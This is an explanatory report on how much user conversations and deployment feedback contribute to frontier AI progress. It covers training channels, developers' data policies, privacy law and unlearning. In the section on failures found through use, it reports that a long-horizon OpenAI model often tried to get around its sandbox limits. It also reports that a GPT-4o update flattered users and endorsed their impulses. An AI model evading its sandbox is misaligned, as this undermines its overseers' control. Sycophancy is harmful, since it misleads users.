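# Do frontier AI labs need public users to improve their models? User data and deployment feedback as inputs to AI progress

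## What can a lab get from its users besides money?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build large language models, programs that answer written requests with text, computer code or actions on a computer. They sell access through chat applications, coding tools and connections to other firms' software. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's stock-market filing. Customers also give these companies information when they type in problems that no employee thought of, rate the answers, complain, give up halfway, or come back with an error message. Deployment feedback means any information that a developer gains because people outside the company use its model.

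Developers and their critics disagree about how much this information adds to the frontier, the highest general capability that any model has reached at a given date. This matters because a lab that learns nothing essential from the public could keep its best models for its own staff, as long as it had other funding.

### How a model is made

Training runs in stages, and user information can enter at each of them, though not equally easily.

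In pretraining, a model processes an enormous amount of text and learns to predict what comes next, picking up grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning on the way. Most of this text comes from the public internet. Programmers, for example, have put 28 million public repositories (archives of software projects) online, with over a billion recorded changes, according to *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*. A developer can also train on its users' conversations. In *The race for human-AI interaction usage data is on*, the startup founder Jeroen Van Hautte (2024) wrote that the leading companies had already used most of the suitable public text, so he expected them to turn to conversations next.

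Post-training comes next and shapes how the model answers and acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate ideal responses written by people or existing models. Users can help indirectly at this stage, since their requests show which situations the training examples should cover, and a developer can turn a conversation that went well into an example.

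Reinforcement learning (RL) comes next. The model writes responses to a request, the developer's system scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score, or reward signal, can come from a person, another model or an ordinary program. OpenAI combines several signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. In April 2025 it added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. For some tasks, a program can compute the reward by running tests on code or checking a proof. Researchers call this a verifiable reward, and where one exists, a thumbs-up adds little information about correctness.

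Before a release, OpenAI runs its own tests, has staff experts try the model, and then gives it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares versions by ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. Users therefore help OpenAI choose among finished candidates as well as train them. The cycle can repeat quickly. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each with new post-training. Those updates focused on personality and helpfulness, however, and such changes do not necessarily make a model more capable.

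### Four channels

User information reaches a developer through four channels, which differ in what they require and in how easily a lab could do without them.

One thing a lab can get from its users is interaction data for training, which records what a user asked, what the model did and what happened next. For example, a user might ask for a spreadsheet formula, paste it in and return with an error message. The model then fixes the formula, and the user moves on to something else. That exchange contains a mistake, its consequence and a correction that apparently worked, and the developer can train on all of it if its policies allow.

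Users can also show a lab which answers they prefer. Explicit feedback is a judgment the user gives on purpose, such as picking the shorter of two summaries of the same report, which the developer stores as preference data. Implicit feedback is a judgment the developer infers from behaviour, for example when a user keeps the model's edit or rephrases a request in irritation. According to *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), user feedback is cheaper and more plentiful than feedback from trained annotators (people whose job is to rate answers), comes with more context, and may come from a more representative population. However, a lab can tell annotators what to look for.

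A lab can discover failures on real tasks without training on anyone's conversations. If a coding tool passes every internal test but breaks on a customer's twenty-year-old database, an engineer can read the complaint and write a new test. OpenAI discovered a failure this way in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. The company's automated tests had generally looked good, and it recognised the problem only in the days after the rollout.

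The people who find such failures may not need to be members of the public. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that failed in new ways the company's existing tests had missed. Earlier models had stopped when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the restricted environment in which they run, but this one often kept trying to get around those limits. OpenAI concluded that a developer must pair tests with limited, monitored deployment, and took the episode as support for releasing models in steps. The episode is good evidence that use reveals failures that tests miss, but because these failures appeared during limited internal use, it is much weaker evidence that a lab needs outside customers.

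Labs also learn from their users what to research. By 2025 OpenAI had noticed that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more often than they had a year before, and it decided to make that use a larger part of its safety work. A rough count of topics is enough to guide research in this way.

### Measuring what users add

It would be easy to look at the sheer quantity of all this, millions of conversations a day in some cases, and conclude that it must be decisive. The quantity settles very little, because a lab without users would not sit idle. It would spend its money on something else. The figure that matters is the counterfactual contribution:

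counterfactual contribution = capability with deployment feedback − capability without it, when the same budget buys the best substitutes

In a hypothetical case, a model scores 60 on a test of office work. Training on user conversations would raise its score to 70, and spending the same amount on paid experts would raise it to 69. The user data would add ten points, but a lab that lost access to it would end up only one point worse off, because it could use the experts instead. If the experts could raise the score only to 62, the user data would be worth eight points. This comparison excludes revenue from users by assuming that the lab has the same budget with or without their data.

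Each channel has its own substitutes, and they need not be equally good.

| What users supply | What the same money could buy |
|---|---|
| Interaction data for training | Experts who carry out tasks; RL environments (simulated workplaces with automatic graders); synthetic data, which models write |
| Preference feedback | Trained annotators; models that grade answers |
| Failures on real tasks | Staff use; hired testers; a small group of outside partners |
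| Guidance on research | Surveys; interviews with professions; the researchers' own judgment |

The advantage a company gets from private data can be short-lived. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Building AI Products That Last*, Kartik Hosanagar recalls BloombergGPT, a model that the financial data company Bloomberg trained on its large private collection. It beat the general model GPT-3 on financial tasks when it appeared, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overtook it within a year. Hosanagar thinks a continuous flow of signals from users keeps its value better than a single stockpile of data, which would favour companies with live products.

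Users' net contribution to a model's progress could even be negative. A public release requires safeguards, interfaces, legal review, arrangements with cloud providers, and extra training for abilities that customers want and the lab does not. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, argues that this work slows a lab's research. If the same engineers would have improved the model faster without a public release, user feedback has to make up for that lost progress before it provides a net benefit.

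### The data network effect

Economists studied a version of this problem before chatbots became popular. In *Is knowledge power?*, Hagiu and Wright describe a cycle they call data-enabled learning, in which a company uses customer data to improve its product, the better product attracts more customers, and those customers supply more data. When one customer's data improves the product for others, the result is a data network effect. *Feedback loops and competitive advantage* (Hagiu, 2024) distinguishes this from the ordinary network effect of a telephone system, where each new subscriber makes the service more valuable directly, without any learning.

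Hagiu and Wright (2023), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*, model competition between firms that learn in two ways. Across-user learning pools data from many customers, while within-user learning improves the product only for the person who supplied the data, as when a thermostat learns one household's habits. An assistant that remembers a user's job and writing style is an example of within-user learning. Its memory gives that user a reason to stay but doesn't advance frontier models.

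Those who expect the cycle to dominate AI usually point to internet search. Van Hautte argued in 2024 that Google had kept its lead by learning from its users' behaviour, and predicted that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Meta would pull away from companies that had models but no large audience. Radsch's *Layered Data Layered Power* (2026) also takes Google's search monopoly as its central case, and argues that market power increasingly comes from controlling future data rather than from accumulated datasets. For coding tools, *The Salience of Data*, from the investor newsletter MBI Deep Dives, cites a 2026 social-media post that attributes the lead of Anthropic's Claude Code partly to its large pool of users. This second-hand remark illustrates the theory but is not a measurement. Van Hautte's forecast has held up only in part, since Anthropic, which he did not mention, became one of the leading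 developers, though it also gained many users along the way.

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), which doubts that data is a barrier to entry, notes that there are few empirical studies of data network effects. Hagiu and Wright, in *Data-enabled learning*, judge that these effects are usually weaker than ordinary network effects and less likely to lock customers in. Much of the reason is that additional data brings diminishing returns. For example, a thermostat learns most of what it needs in a short time, so a newcomer with modest sales can catch up.

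A little arithmetic shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that a model's error rate falls with the 0.1 power of the amount of data D:

error = k × D^(−0.1)

where k is a constant. The exponent is only an illustration, since the real one depends on the task and the kind of data. Ten times the data multiplies the error by 10^(−0.1), or about 0.79, a cut of about 21%. The next tenfold increase takes 21% off what remains, so a hundred times the data still leaves 63% of the original error. Halving the error takes 2^10 times the data, roughly a thousandfold. Seen from the other side, a lab with half as much data of the same quality would have an error rate only 7% higher.

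The formula can understate the disadvantage of a lab without users, because it measures errors and the value of removing an error varies. Hagiu and Wright give the example of driver-assistance systems, where the last fraction of a percentage point in accuracy is worth more than all the early gains because lives depend on it. Something similar holds for a model that works through long tasks. If it makes a fatal mistake on 1% of steps, it finishes a 100-step task about 37% of the time. With 21% fewer of these mistakes, it finishes about 45% of the time.

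The formula also assumes more data of the same kind, and some kinds of data have no cheap substitute. Makers of spam filters can buy the data they need, but x.ai, a startup whose software agent arranged meetings by email, had to put the agent to use to get its data. Hagiu and Wright quote the founder's answer to the fear that Google, with its calendars and mailboxes, would crush him. He said Google had no relevant data at all, because nobody had recorded how people reply to a software agent that negotiates with them. Developers of today's agents face the same difficulty whenever the outcome depends on how a person or an institution reacts.

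Other features weaken the cycle. Data goes stale, and complaints about last year's model may describe mistakes that this year's no longer makes. Rivals can also copy any improvement they can see, so a lab with no customers could learn something from its competitors' customers by watching which products succeed.

### Could a lab keep its models to itself?

In November 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that people in and around the two companies were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. The report drew on more than two dozen sources. Fear of what the models might do drives the debate, but how much such a policy would slow progress depends on what users provide that a lab couldn't get elsewhere. If they provide only money, a lab with other funding could stop public releases without falling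 behind, but if they provide something irreplaceable, it must keep releasing models to keep pace.

Patel expects the leading labs to choose secrecy unless someone stops them. He thinks the drawbacks of releasing the best models are growing and the benefits are shrinking, because the largest gains will come from recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build stronger AI systems. That work does not require a model to be good at making animated videos or PowerPoint slides. He proposes requiring labs to give the public access to a model for at least 90 days before using it to build the next one, which makes sense only if labs could otherwise advance without the public. Mowshowitz similarly reads Anthropic's filing as showing that its core business plan is to achieve recursive self-improvement, and the company says it will lose to rivals if it fails.

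In *Living One Model Ahead*, Liberty (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, calling the model Astra "probably our biggest competitive advantage" while it was not generally available. Sottiaux also said that Astra had let his team bring some plans forward by six months. His account shows that private use of a strong model is very valuable to its owner, but not that OpenAI could have done without users, since it built Astra after years of serving them.

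In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan takes the opposing view that the external world limits the speed of AI development and will continue to do so. A model must be used in real conditions before anyone learns what it gets wrong, and more computers do not speed that up much. *Beware delaying public deployment* accepts that selected researchers, officials and businesses could provide some of the benefits of a release, but argues that full public use is valuable for understanding what a model can do.

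Cotra suggested that the two positions could be distinguished by how well training on easily collected data, from games, simulations and a company's internal use, carries over to messier tasks such as booking flights. If it carries over well, a lab can produce most of its training material in-house. If it doesn't, people have to try the model on real bookings, though a lab might be able to pay a few thousand people to do that rather than rely on public users.

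## Which developers train on user conversations, and how do the conversations reach the model?

*User Privacy and Large Language Models*, by King, Klyman and colleagues, found that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all appeared to train on consumers' conversations unless the user objected. The study reviewed 28 of the companies' policy documents, mostly as they stood in May 2025. For Amazon, the finding relied on a notice inside its Nova chatbot, because the company's written privacy policies did not mention AI training. The study covered only US companies, and Chinese developers' terms may differ.

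OpenAI says in *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations unless they opt out. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* makes training depend on a setting called Keep Activity. xAI (2025), which develops the Grok chatbot and is now called SpaceXAI, offers a switch labelled "Improve the model". The table below takes Anthropic's terms from its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, and Microsoft's and Meta's from King and colleagues. An API is a connection through which other firms' software uses a model.

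| Developer | How a consumer can stop training | How long the developer keeps chats | What stays out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Turn off model improvement in the data controls | Up to 30 days after the user deletes them; longer if already de-identified, or for security or legal reasons | Temporary chats; business, education and healthcare workspaces; the API |
| Anthropic | Turn off the training setting | Five years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days | Deleted chats; work, government and education plans; the API |
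| Google | Turn off Keep Activity | 18 months by default; 72 hours with the setting off; up to three years for chats that reviewers have read | Temporary chats; audio and live video, by default |
| xAI, now SpaceXAI | Turn off "Improve the model" | Up to 30 days after the user deletes them, with exceptions like OpenAI's | Private Chats; business customers |
| Microsoft | Opt out | A limited period | Uploaded files; chats of signed-in users under 18 |
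| Meta | No clear route | Indefinitely | Private messages on its other services |

These settings have gaps, the widest of which concerns explicit feedback. If a Gemini user has turned off Keep Activity but then sends a comment about an answer, Google collects the comment and the user's last 24 hours of chats, and may use both to improve its models. xAI may likewise train on feedback from people who have opted out. Some people outside the EU and UK, which have stricter privacy laws, cannot opt out at all when they use Grok without logging in. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, part of an index of how openly developers describe their models, gave xAI no points on whether it tells users that their data helps build the model.

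### Anthropic's change of course

Until September 2025, Anthropic trained only on chats from consumers who had explicitly agreed, according to King and colleagues. It then made the chats and coding sessions of Free, Pro and Max users available for training if their settings allowed it. Existing users had to decide by 8 October 2025 to keep using Claude, and new users decide when they sign up. Anthropic presents this as giving people a choice. Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025) describes it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because the company may now train on conversations unless the user disables the setting. The July 2026 entry in Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* confirms that consumers still control whether their conversations are used this way.

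For people who allow training, Anthropic also extended retention from 30 days to five years. heise online's *Opt-out required* reports the company's explanation that a model released today began development 18 to 24 months ago, and that consistent data over longer periods make a model's behaviour more stable and predictable. Under the old limit, a conversation would have been deleted long before most of that work was finished, but Anthropic can now use it for several generations of models.

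Anthropic said the data would help future models improve at coding, analysis and reasoning. It also expected its systems for detecting harmful content to become more accurate and to flag fewer harmless conversations. It gave no figures, and it wanted users to leave the setting on, so this is weak evidence about the size of the gain. The decision to train on chats is somewhat better evidence, because not doing so had set Anthropic apart from its competitors, as heise online notes, and it presumably expected something worthwhile in return. But Anthropic had already become one of the leading developers without training on consumer chats by default, so doing so was evidently not necessary for reaching the frontier at that time, though it could still learn from feedback, from people who had opted in and from complaints.

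### From log to training

A conversation is eligible for training if it comes from a consumer account with the setting on and the user has neither made it temporary nor deleted it in time. The developer then tries to remove information that identifies the user. OpenAI has published one tool for this, a small model called Privacy Filter, and says it uses an adapted version in its own privacy work, but doesn't specify whether every training conversation passes through it. Privacy Filter processes a text in one pass and labels anything in eight categories, including names, private dates, account numbers and passwords. Software then replaces the labeled text with placeholders.

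In OpenAI's example, the names, phone number, email address, project file number and launch date are removed from an email about a product launch, and the rest is kept. This protects the sender, but it can remove information a model needed, for instance if the user had asked for help with the schedule.

On a standard test, Privacy Filter finds 98% of personal details, and 94% of what it masks is personal. If it did equally well on real chats and its errors were independent, it would have about an 18% chance of missing at least one detail in a conversation containing ten. OpenAI warns that the filter is not an anonymisation tool and can miss unusual identifiers.

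Next the developer chooses which conversations people will read. Google says that reviewers see a subset. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reports, from leaked internal documents, that OpenAI has hired hundreds of contractors to review conversations. They read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation, and rate and criticise the chatbot's replies. They do not see usernames, but OpenAI acknowledged to Cox that sensitive details can get past its filters. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review.

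The number of readers limits how much of the pool can pass through this step. Suppose 500 contractors each read 100 conversations a day, five days a week. They would read 250,000 a week, or about one for every 3,600 of ChatGPT's more than 900 million users. A developer with a hundredth as many users could still give the same contractors a full workload, though its sample would contain fewer rare problems. Where human judgment is the limit, most of a very large audience therefore adds little, but a company that uses models to grade conversations can process far more of them.

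Cox presents the contractors as an important and overlooked reason why the models improve. He describes goals from the documents, such as making ChatGPT less sycophantic (less inclined to please users at the expense of accuracy) and stopping it from presenting itself as human. These goals concern the model's conduct, so they don't show that the ratings made it better at mathematics or programming.

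A conversation that gets through these steps can enter training in several forms. Google's reviewers suggest better responses, which the company uses to improve its models' future answers. Such responses can serve as examples for supervised fine-tuning. Ratings can provide the reward in reinforcement learning, either directly or through a second model trained to predict what raters would prefer. The user's request often stays useful longest. The old reply came from an old model, but a developer can give the same request to a new model and score the new answers without the user's involvement. Researchers call these answers on-policy data because the version of the model in training produced them.

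Developers can also turn conversations into tests. When business customers choose to share API data, OpenAI uses it to identify patterns of use, measure quality and inform training.

These forms carry very different amounts of the user's knowledge. A model that practises on a chemist's question may learn to handle similar questions, but one trained on the full transcript may also pick up the chemist's corrections and unpublished ideas. The programmer Simon Willison complains in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that he cannot tell what a lab means when it speaks of using his data "to improve model performance".

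### The dispute over a mathematician's drafts

Willison was responding to a case that made the question urgent. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, announced that an internal system had proved that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down, settling one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had spent almost a year working on closely related problems using several AI models, and had been putting their drafts into OpenAI's Codex.

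Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on those sessions or had access to them. According to his account, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, and he got no answer when he asked again about training. He said he did not know whether OpenAI had used the data and was not accusing anyone.

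OpenAI said in its announcement that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before publication. It added that it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. According to Smithsonian Magazine, OpenAI told the New York Times a day later that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not possibly have influenced the system, even through training. Those two months include the breakthrough that Willison dates to 15 August but exclude most of the year's earlier work, and the statement doesn't cover Alpöge's prompts.

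The two efforts may have resembled each other for other reasons. According to Quanta Magazine, both relied heavily on a strategy developed by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. OpenAI says that the proofs differ significantly, and that the two teams proved different results even for the simpler Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's successful group of about 10,000 agents used computing power that cost millions of dollars.

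OpenAI did act on one piece of outside information, a rumour that two of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, had been solved. It began the project on 1 September after hearing this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote, "We were curious if ours could do it too." The rumour gave OpenAI a reason to think such problems were within reach, but a lab can hear a rumour like this without having public users.

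The dispute is therefore poor evidence that user conversations improved the model's mathematics, though it doesn't rule out that they helped. It also suggests that one person's contribution can be hard to trace once a developer has separated the text from the account. A lab could still measure the conversations' overall value by training one model with them and another without, but OpenAI reported no such comparison in its announcement.

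A second mathematician, Andreas Thom of TU Dresden, has asked whether his private ChatGPT sessions contributed to another OpenAI result, the first known example of a non-sofic group, as Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* reports. OpenAI acknowledged that this proof drew heavily on earlier work by Thom and his colleague Gábor Kun, according to InternetUA's *Математик Андреас Том просить OpenAI довести, що вона не використала його роботу* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of reporting by The Verge. Thom was struck by the model's skilled, detailed use of methods that were neither the most obvious nor the most promising, though the model could also have learned them from his earlier work. He also pointed out that removing a name from a conversation does not remove the mathematical idea, which is true whether or not his sessions were used.

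### What the exemptions leave out

Much of the most valuable professional work is not covered by the consumer settings. By default, OpenAI excludes data from its Business, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare workspaces and its API from training. Anthropic excludes data from its work, government and education plans and its API, including access through Amazon's and Google's clouds. King and colleagues found that developers typically exclude business data, which they describe as a two-tiered system. A hospital that summarises patient records or a bank that repairs its payment software will probably use one of these services, so the developer will earn revenue from the work but not receive the conversations as training data.

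A developer with many users can therefore end up with little useful data. In an invented example, 500 of 1,000 conversations come from businesses and another 150 from consumers who have opted out or used temporary chats. If one in ten of the remaining 350 involves difficult professional work, the developer has 35 of these to learn from, and the user will come back to report whether the answer worked in only some of them. The excluded conversations are probably not a random sample, since people with confidential work have the strongest reason to opt out.

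Some professional work still reaches the model. Anthropic's consumer terms cover Claude Code when people use it with a Pro or Max account, so a freelancer's real projects can be used for training. Businesses can still report failures and volunteer their data. OpenAI lets organisations share feedback, test data or API traffic, and they can choose to do this for a single project. A lab without public users could try to buy similar access from a few companies, so this kind of data is easier to replace than the size of ChatGPT's audience might suggest.

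Developers take a risk when they collect more data than customers expect. In July 2026 a security researcher reported that Grok Build, SpaceXAI's coding tool, was uploading much more of customers' code than its tasks required, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). SpaceXAI then promised to delete all the user data it had uploaded up to that point, including any that might have been useful for training.

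## How far does privacy law limit training on user conversations?

In the European Union, a developer may train on people's conversations only if it can justify doing so under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. The regulation covers any company that offers services to people in the EU, wherever the company is based. It applies to all information about an identifiable person, so replacing a name with a code isn't enough if the rest of the chat reveals who the user is. Regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover and order it to stop using the data.

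### What a developer has to do

Before training on chats, a developer needs a legal basis, one of six justifications in the regulation. One is consent, which the user actively gives and can later withdraw. Another is legitimate interest, which lets a company use data without asking if its reasons outweigh the interests of the people concerned. AI companies already often rely on it for training, although this is legally controversial, as Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Daten-Omnibus*.

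Purpose limitation restricts what a company can do with data it already holds. A company that collected a message to answer it can train on that message only if the company announced training as a purpose at the time or if training is compatible with the original purpose.

The company must also tell people about its plans before it starts. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) supervises many of the largest technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. According to *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* (Woollacott, 2026), 72% of the DPC's supervision decisions involved transparency. The DPC has told companies that explaining afterwards cannot make up for a missing notice.

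Under the GDPR, people can object when a company relies on legitimate interest to use their data, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. They can also ask for erasure, for example after a successful objection. The GDPR bans the use of sensitive data, such as data about health, religion, politics or sexual orientation, unless one of a few exceptions applies. Explicit consent is one of these exceptions, but legitimate interest is not.

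### The legitimate-interest test on one conversation

Suppose a woman in Lyon asks a chatbot to help her write to her landlord about damp in her flat. She names the landlord, says the damp is making her eight-year-old son's asthma worse, and rejects the first draft as too aggressive. The developer wants to train on this exchange.

To rely on legitimate interests, a lab must first name an interest that is lawful, specific and real. Improving an assistant that helps people write would probably pass. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, gives developing a conversational assistant as an example in *Opinion 28/2024* (2024).

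The developer must then show that it needs the data and could not reasonably achieve the same result in a less intrusive way. It doesn't need the landlord's name to learn that the draft was too aggressive, so it should remove the name. A regulator could also ask whether invented letters or paid writers would work just as well. The developer's legal case for using private chats is therefore weaker if good substitutes exist.

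Finally, the developer has to balance its interest against the rights of everyone in the conversation. The woman may have seen a clear notice and had an easy way to opt out, which would help the developer's case. But the landlord and the boy saw no notice, and the DPC's definition of the test in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) gives particular weight to children's interests. The information about asthma is also health data, so the developer needs a separate exception for it even if everything else passes. A cautious developer would keep the request and the complaint about tone, and delete the rest. It would lose little if it only wanted to teach the model to write better letters, but much more if it wanted to teach it how damp affects asthma.

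### When the model itself contains personal data

The GDPR can still apply to a model after training, even though the model consists of numbers rather than stored conversations. Under an EDPB opinion adopted in December 2024, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous, and so falls outside the GDPR, only if two risks are insignificant. The first is that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set from the model, and the second is that such data could appear in answers to ordinary queries. Regulators decide case by case and must consider all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data.

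The consequences of unlawful training depend on whether the model still contains personal data. If it does and the same company deploys it, a regulator has to judge how far the original violation makes the deployment unlawful too. If a different company deploys it, that company should first check whether the developer trained it lawfully. If the model is truly anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to its operation, and the earlier violation doesn't make later use unlawful. The developer can still face a penalty for the unlawful training.

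The EDPB also said that regulators could order a company to erase the unlawfully processed part of a dataset, the whole dataset or the model itself. Losing a model would harm a frontier lab far more than most fines would. But regulators can choose milder measures, and the leading European cases ended in suspensions, promises or fines.

### What happened in the leading cases

Italy's data protection authority acted first, ordering OpenAI in March 2023 to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks, then restored access after adding notices, a form for objecting to training, and age checks. In December 2024 the authority announced a €15 million fine, partly because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and reportedly annulled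 it a year later. Even if the fine had stood, it would have been small for a frontier lab. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned that much revenue every two to three hours.

The DPC went to court more quickly over X, the social network whose public posts xAI used to train Grok. In August 2024 the DPC asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order, and X agreed to stop using the European users' posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August. X made this commitment permanent in September, and the DPC dropped the case. In April 2025 the DPC opened a formal inquiry into the use of Europeans' posts for training. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists the inquiry among its new ones and reports no outcome yet.

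The most important ruling for developers came on 23 May 2025, when the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused a consumer organisation's request to stop Meta from training on public Facebook and Instagram posts. The judges accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and saw no equally effective, less intrusive alternative. Users could object or make their posts private. The ruling was interim and followed only a brief examination, so it did not settle the matter for other courts. It also gives weaker support for training on chats, because people expect strangers to read their public posts but usually not the medical questions they ask a chatbot.

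Before the ruling, Meta had spent almost a year negotiating with the DPC. It paused its plan in June 2024 at the regulator's request, and later improved its notices, objection form and filters. The DPC says it neither approved the training nor found it compliant, and it required Meta to report on its safeguards after a training run with European data. Meta could therefore go ahead without knowing whether the regulator would later object.

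### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission wants to reduce this uncertainty. In November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology law. One of them, a new GDPR article, would explicitly allow companies to process personal data for AI development and operation on the basis of legitimate interest.

In April 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, rejected the article in a draft, as Agence Europe reported in *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. This went further than the privacy authorities had asked, since the EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor had supported the idea on condition that lawmakers added safeguards. By October the member states had restored the article as Article 88bis, and on 21 October they adopted it as part of their negotiating position.

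The article is not yet law. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*), and the institutions can negotiate a final text only after that. In early October, the camps in Parliament were still far apart (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, though Germany's objections included the lack of an impact assessment and the rules on cookies.

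Under the Council's text, companies would still have to balance interests and respect objections, as Cornelißen explains. Sensitive data could appear in training material only incidentally. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if this were technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties. This exception for incidental data fits scraped web pages better than chats, since people often tell a chatbot about an illness because they want help with it. An earlier Council draft excluded prompt data altogether, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. If the final law includes that exclusion, the exception will help developers much less with conversations than with web text.

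The privacy organisation noyb opposes the whole article. In *AI* (2026), it argues that regulators would automatically assume that an AI company's interest is strong enough, even for people who never used its products and for data they entered decades ago. It also argues that the article's safeguards would add nothing, because the same duties already apply to all processing. Its founder, Max Schrems, calls the plan "nothing but a digital expropriation of Europeans". He also expects the plan to help large American companies more than European ones, because the American companies already hold the most data.

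Supporters read the article more narrowly. In *The Digital Omnibus*, the law firm Loyens & Loeff says that under the Commission's proposal companies would still have to show necessity, use as little data as possible and inform people. Ireland's minister Thomas Byrne said the wider package would reduce compliance costs and boost innovation, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Businesses also want predictability. In *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, the Swedish employers' federation called the Council's earlier retreat a step in the wrong direction. Meta also argues that models need European data to understand local dialects, humour and customs.

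If regulators continue to apply the balancing test seriously, the article will mostly confirm what developers already do. But it would make it very hard to argue that training on personal data requires consent in principle, and a consent requirement could remove most conversations from training.

### The United States and China

The United States has no general federal privacy law. California has one of the strongest state laws, but it doesn't require companies to have a legal basis for training on their customers' data. China's rules are closer to Europe's on paper, and its privacy law has no equivalent of legitimate interest.

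| | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to train | Legal basis, usually legitimate interest | No legal basis, but the use must fit what the company disclosed and what people reasonably expect | Usually consent |
| How users can stop it | Object | No general right; they can opt out of the sale of their data | A switch, which a technical standard says should take no more than four clicks |
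| Sensitive data | Ban with exceptions | Right to limit some uses | Separate consent |

In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act when a company breaks its promises. In February 2024 it warned that a company might be acting unfairly or deceptively if it quietly changed its terms to allow AI training on data it had already collected. A developer can reduce this risk by announcing the change clearly and asking users to choose whether to allow training, as Anthropic did in 2025.

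The FTC has also made companies delete models. In 2021 it ordered Everalbum, a photo app that had misled users about face recognition, to delete the photos of people who had closed their accounts and the algorithms it had developed with users' photos. In 2022 it imposed a similar order on WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over an app that collected children's data without their parents' permission. Those models were far smaller and cheaper to replace than a frontier language model, so the cases do not show that the FTC would order a leading lab to delete one.

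China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to have consent or another lawful ground to train on personal data. Providers must also protect what users type and handle deletion requests. In December 2025 the internet regulator proposed requiring separate consent for training on conversations with companion-like chatbots, where people tend to reveal the most. These rules give Chinese developers no obvious legal advantage in using chats, although practice also depends on enforcement.

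### Why deleting a chat doesn't delete what the model learned

When a user deletes a conversation, the developer can remove it from its servers and from future training sets. A model that has already trained on the conversation remains the same. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, in small steps. In simplified form, each step is:

new weights = old weights − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)

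Here η is the size of the step, and each g is the change computed from one example in the batch. One chat contributes one g among many. Its effect spreads over the whole model, and the developer normally doesn't record it. Adding g back later would not be enough to undo that effect, because every subsequent step started from weights that the chat had already altered.

The reliable way to remove a conversation from a model is to train it again without that conversation, which is far too expensive to do for each request. A developer can reduce the amount of retraining by splitting the data among several smaller models and retraining only the one that saw the deleted item, but this usually makes the combined system less capable. The developer can also wait and leave the conversation out of the next model, so that it disappears from the newest product after some months, although a synthetic example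 based on it may survive.

Researchers are developing cheaper methods known as machine unlearning. One approach trains the model to predict the unwanted text less accurately while preserving its performance on everything else. This can stop a model from repeating a particular passage, but it often hides the knowledge without removing it. In 2024 Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found that models retained about 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget after unlearning with methods designed to keep them useful. That rose to about 83% when the researchers stored the weights less precisely, a routine way to save memory.

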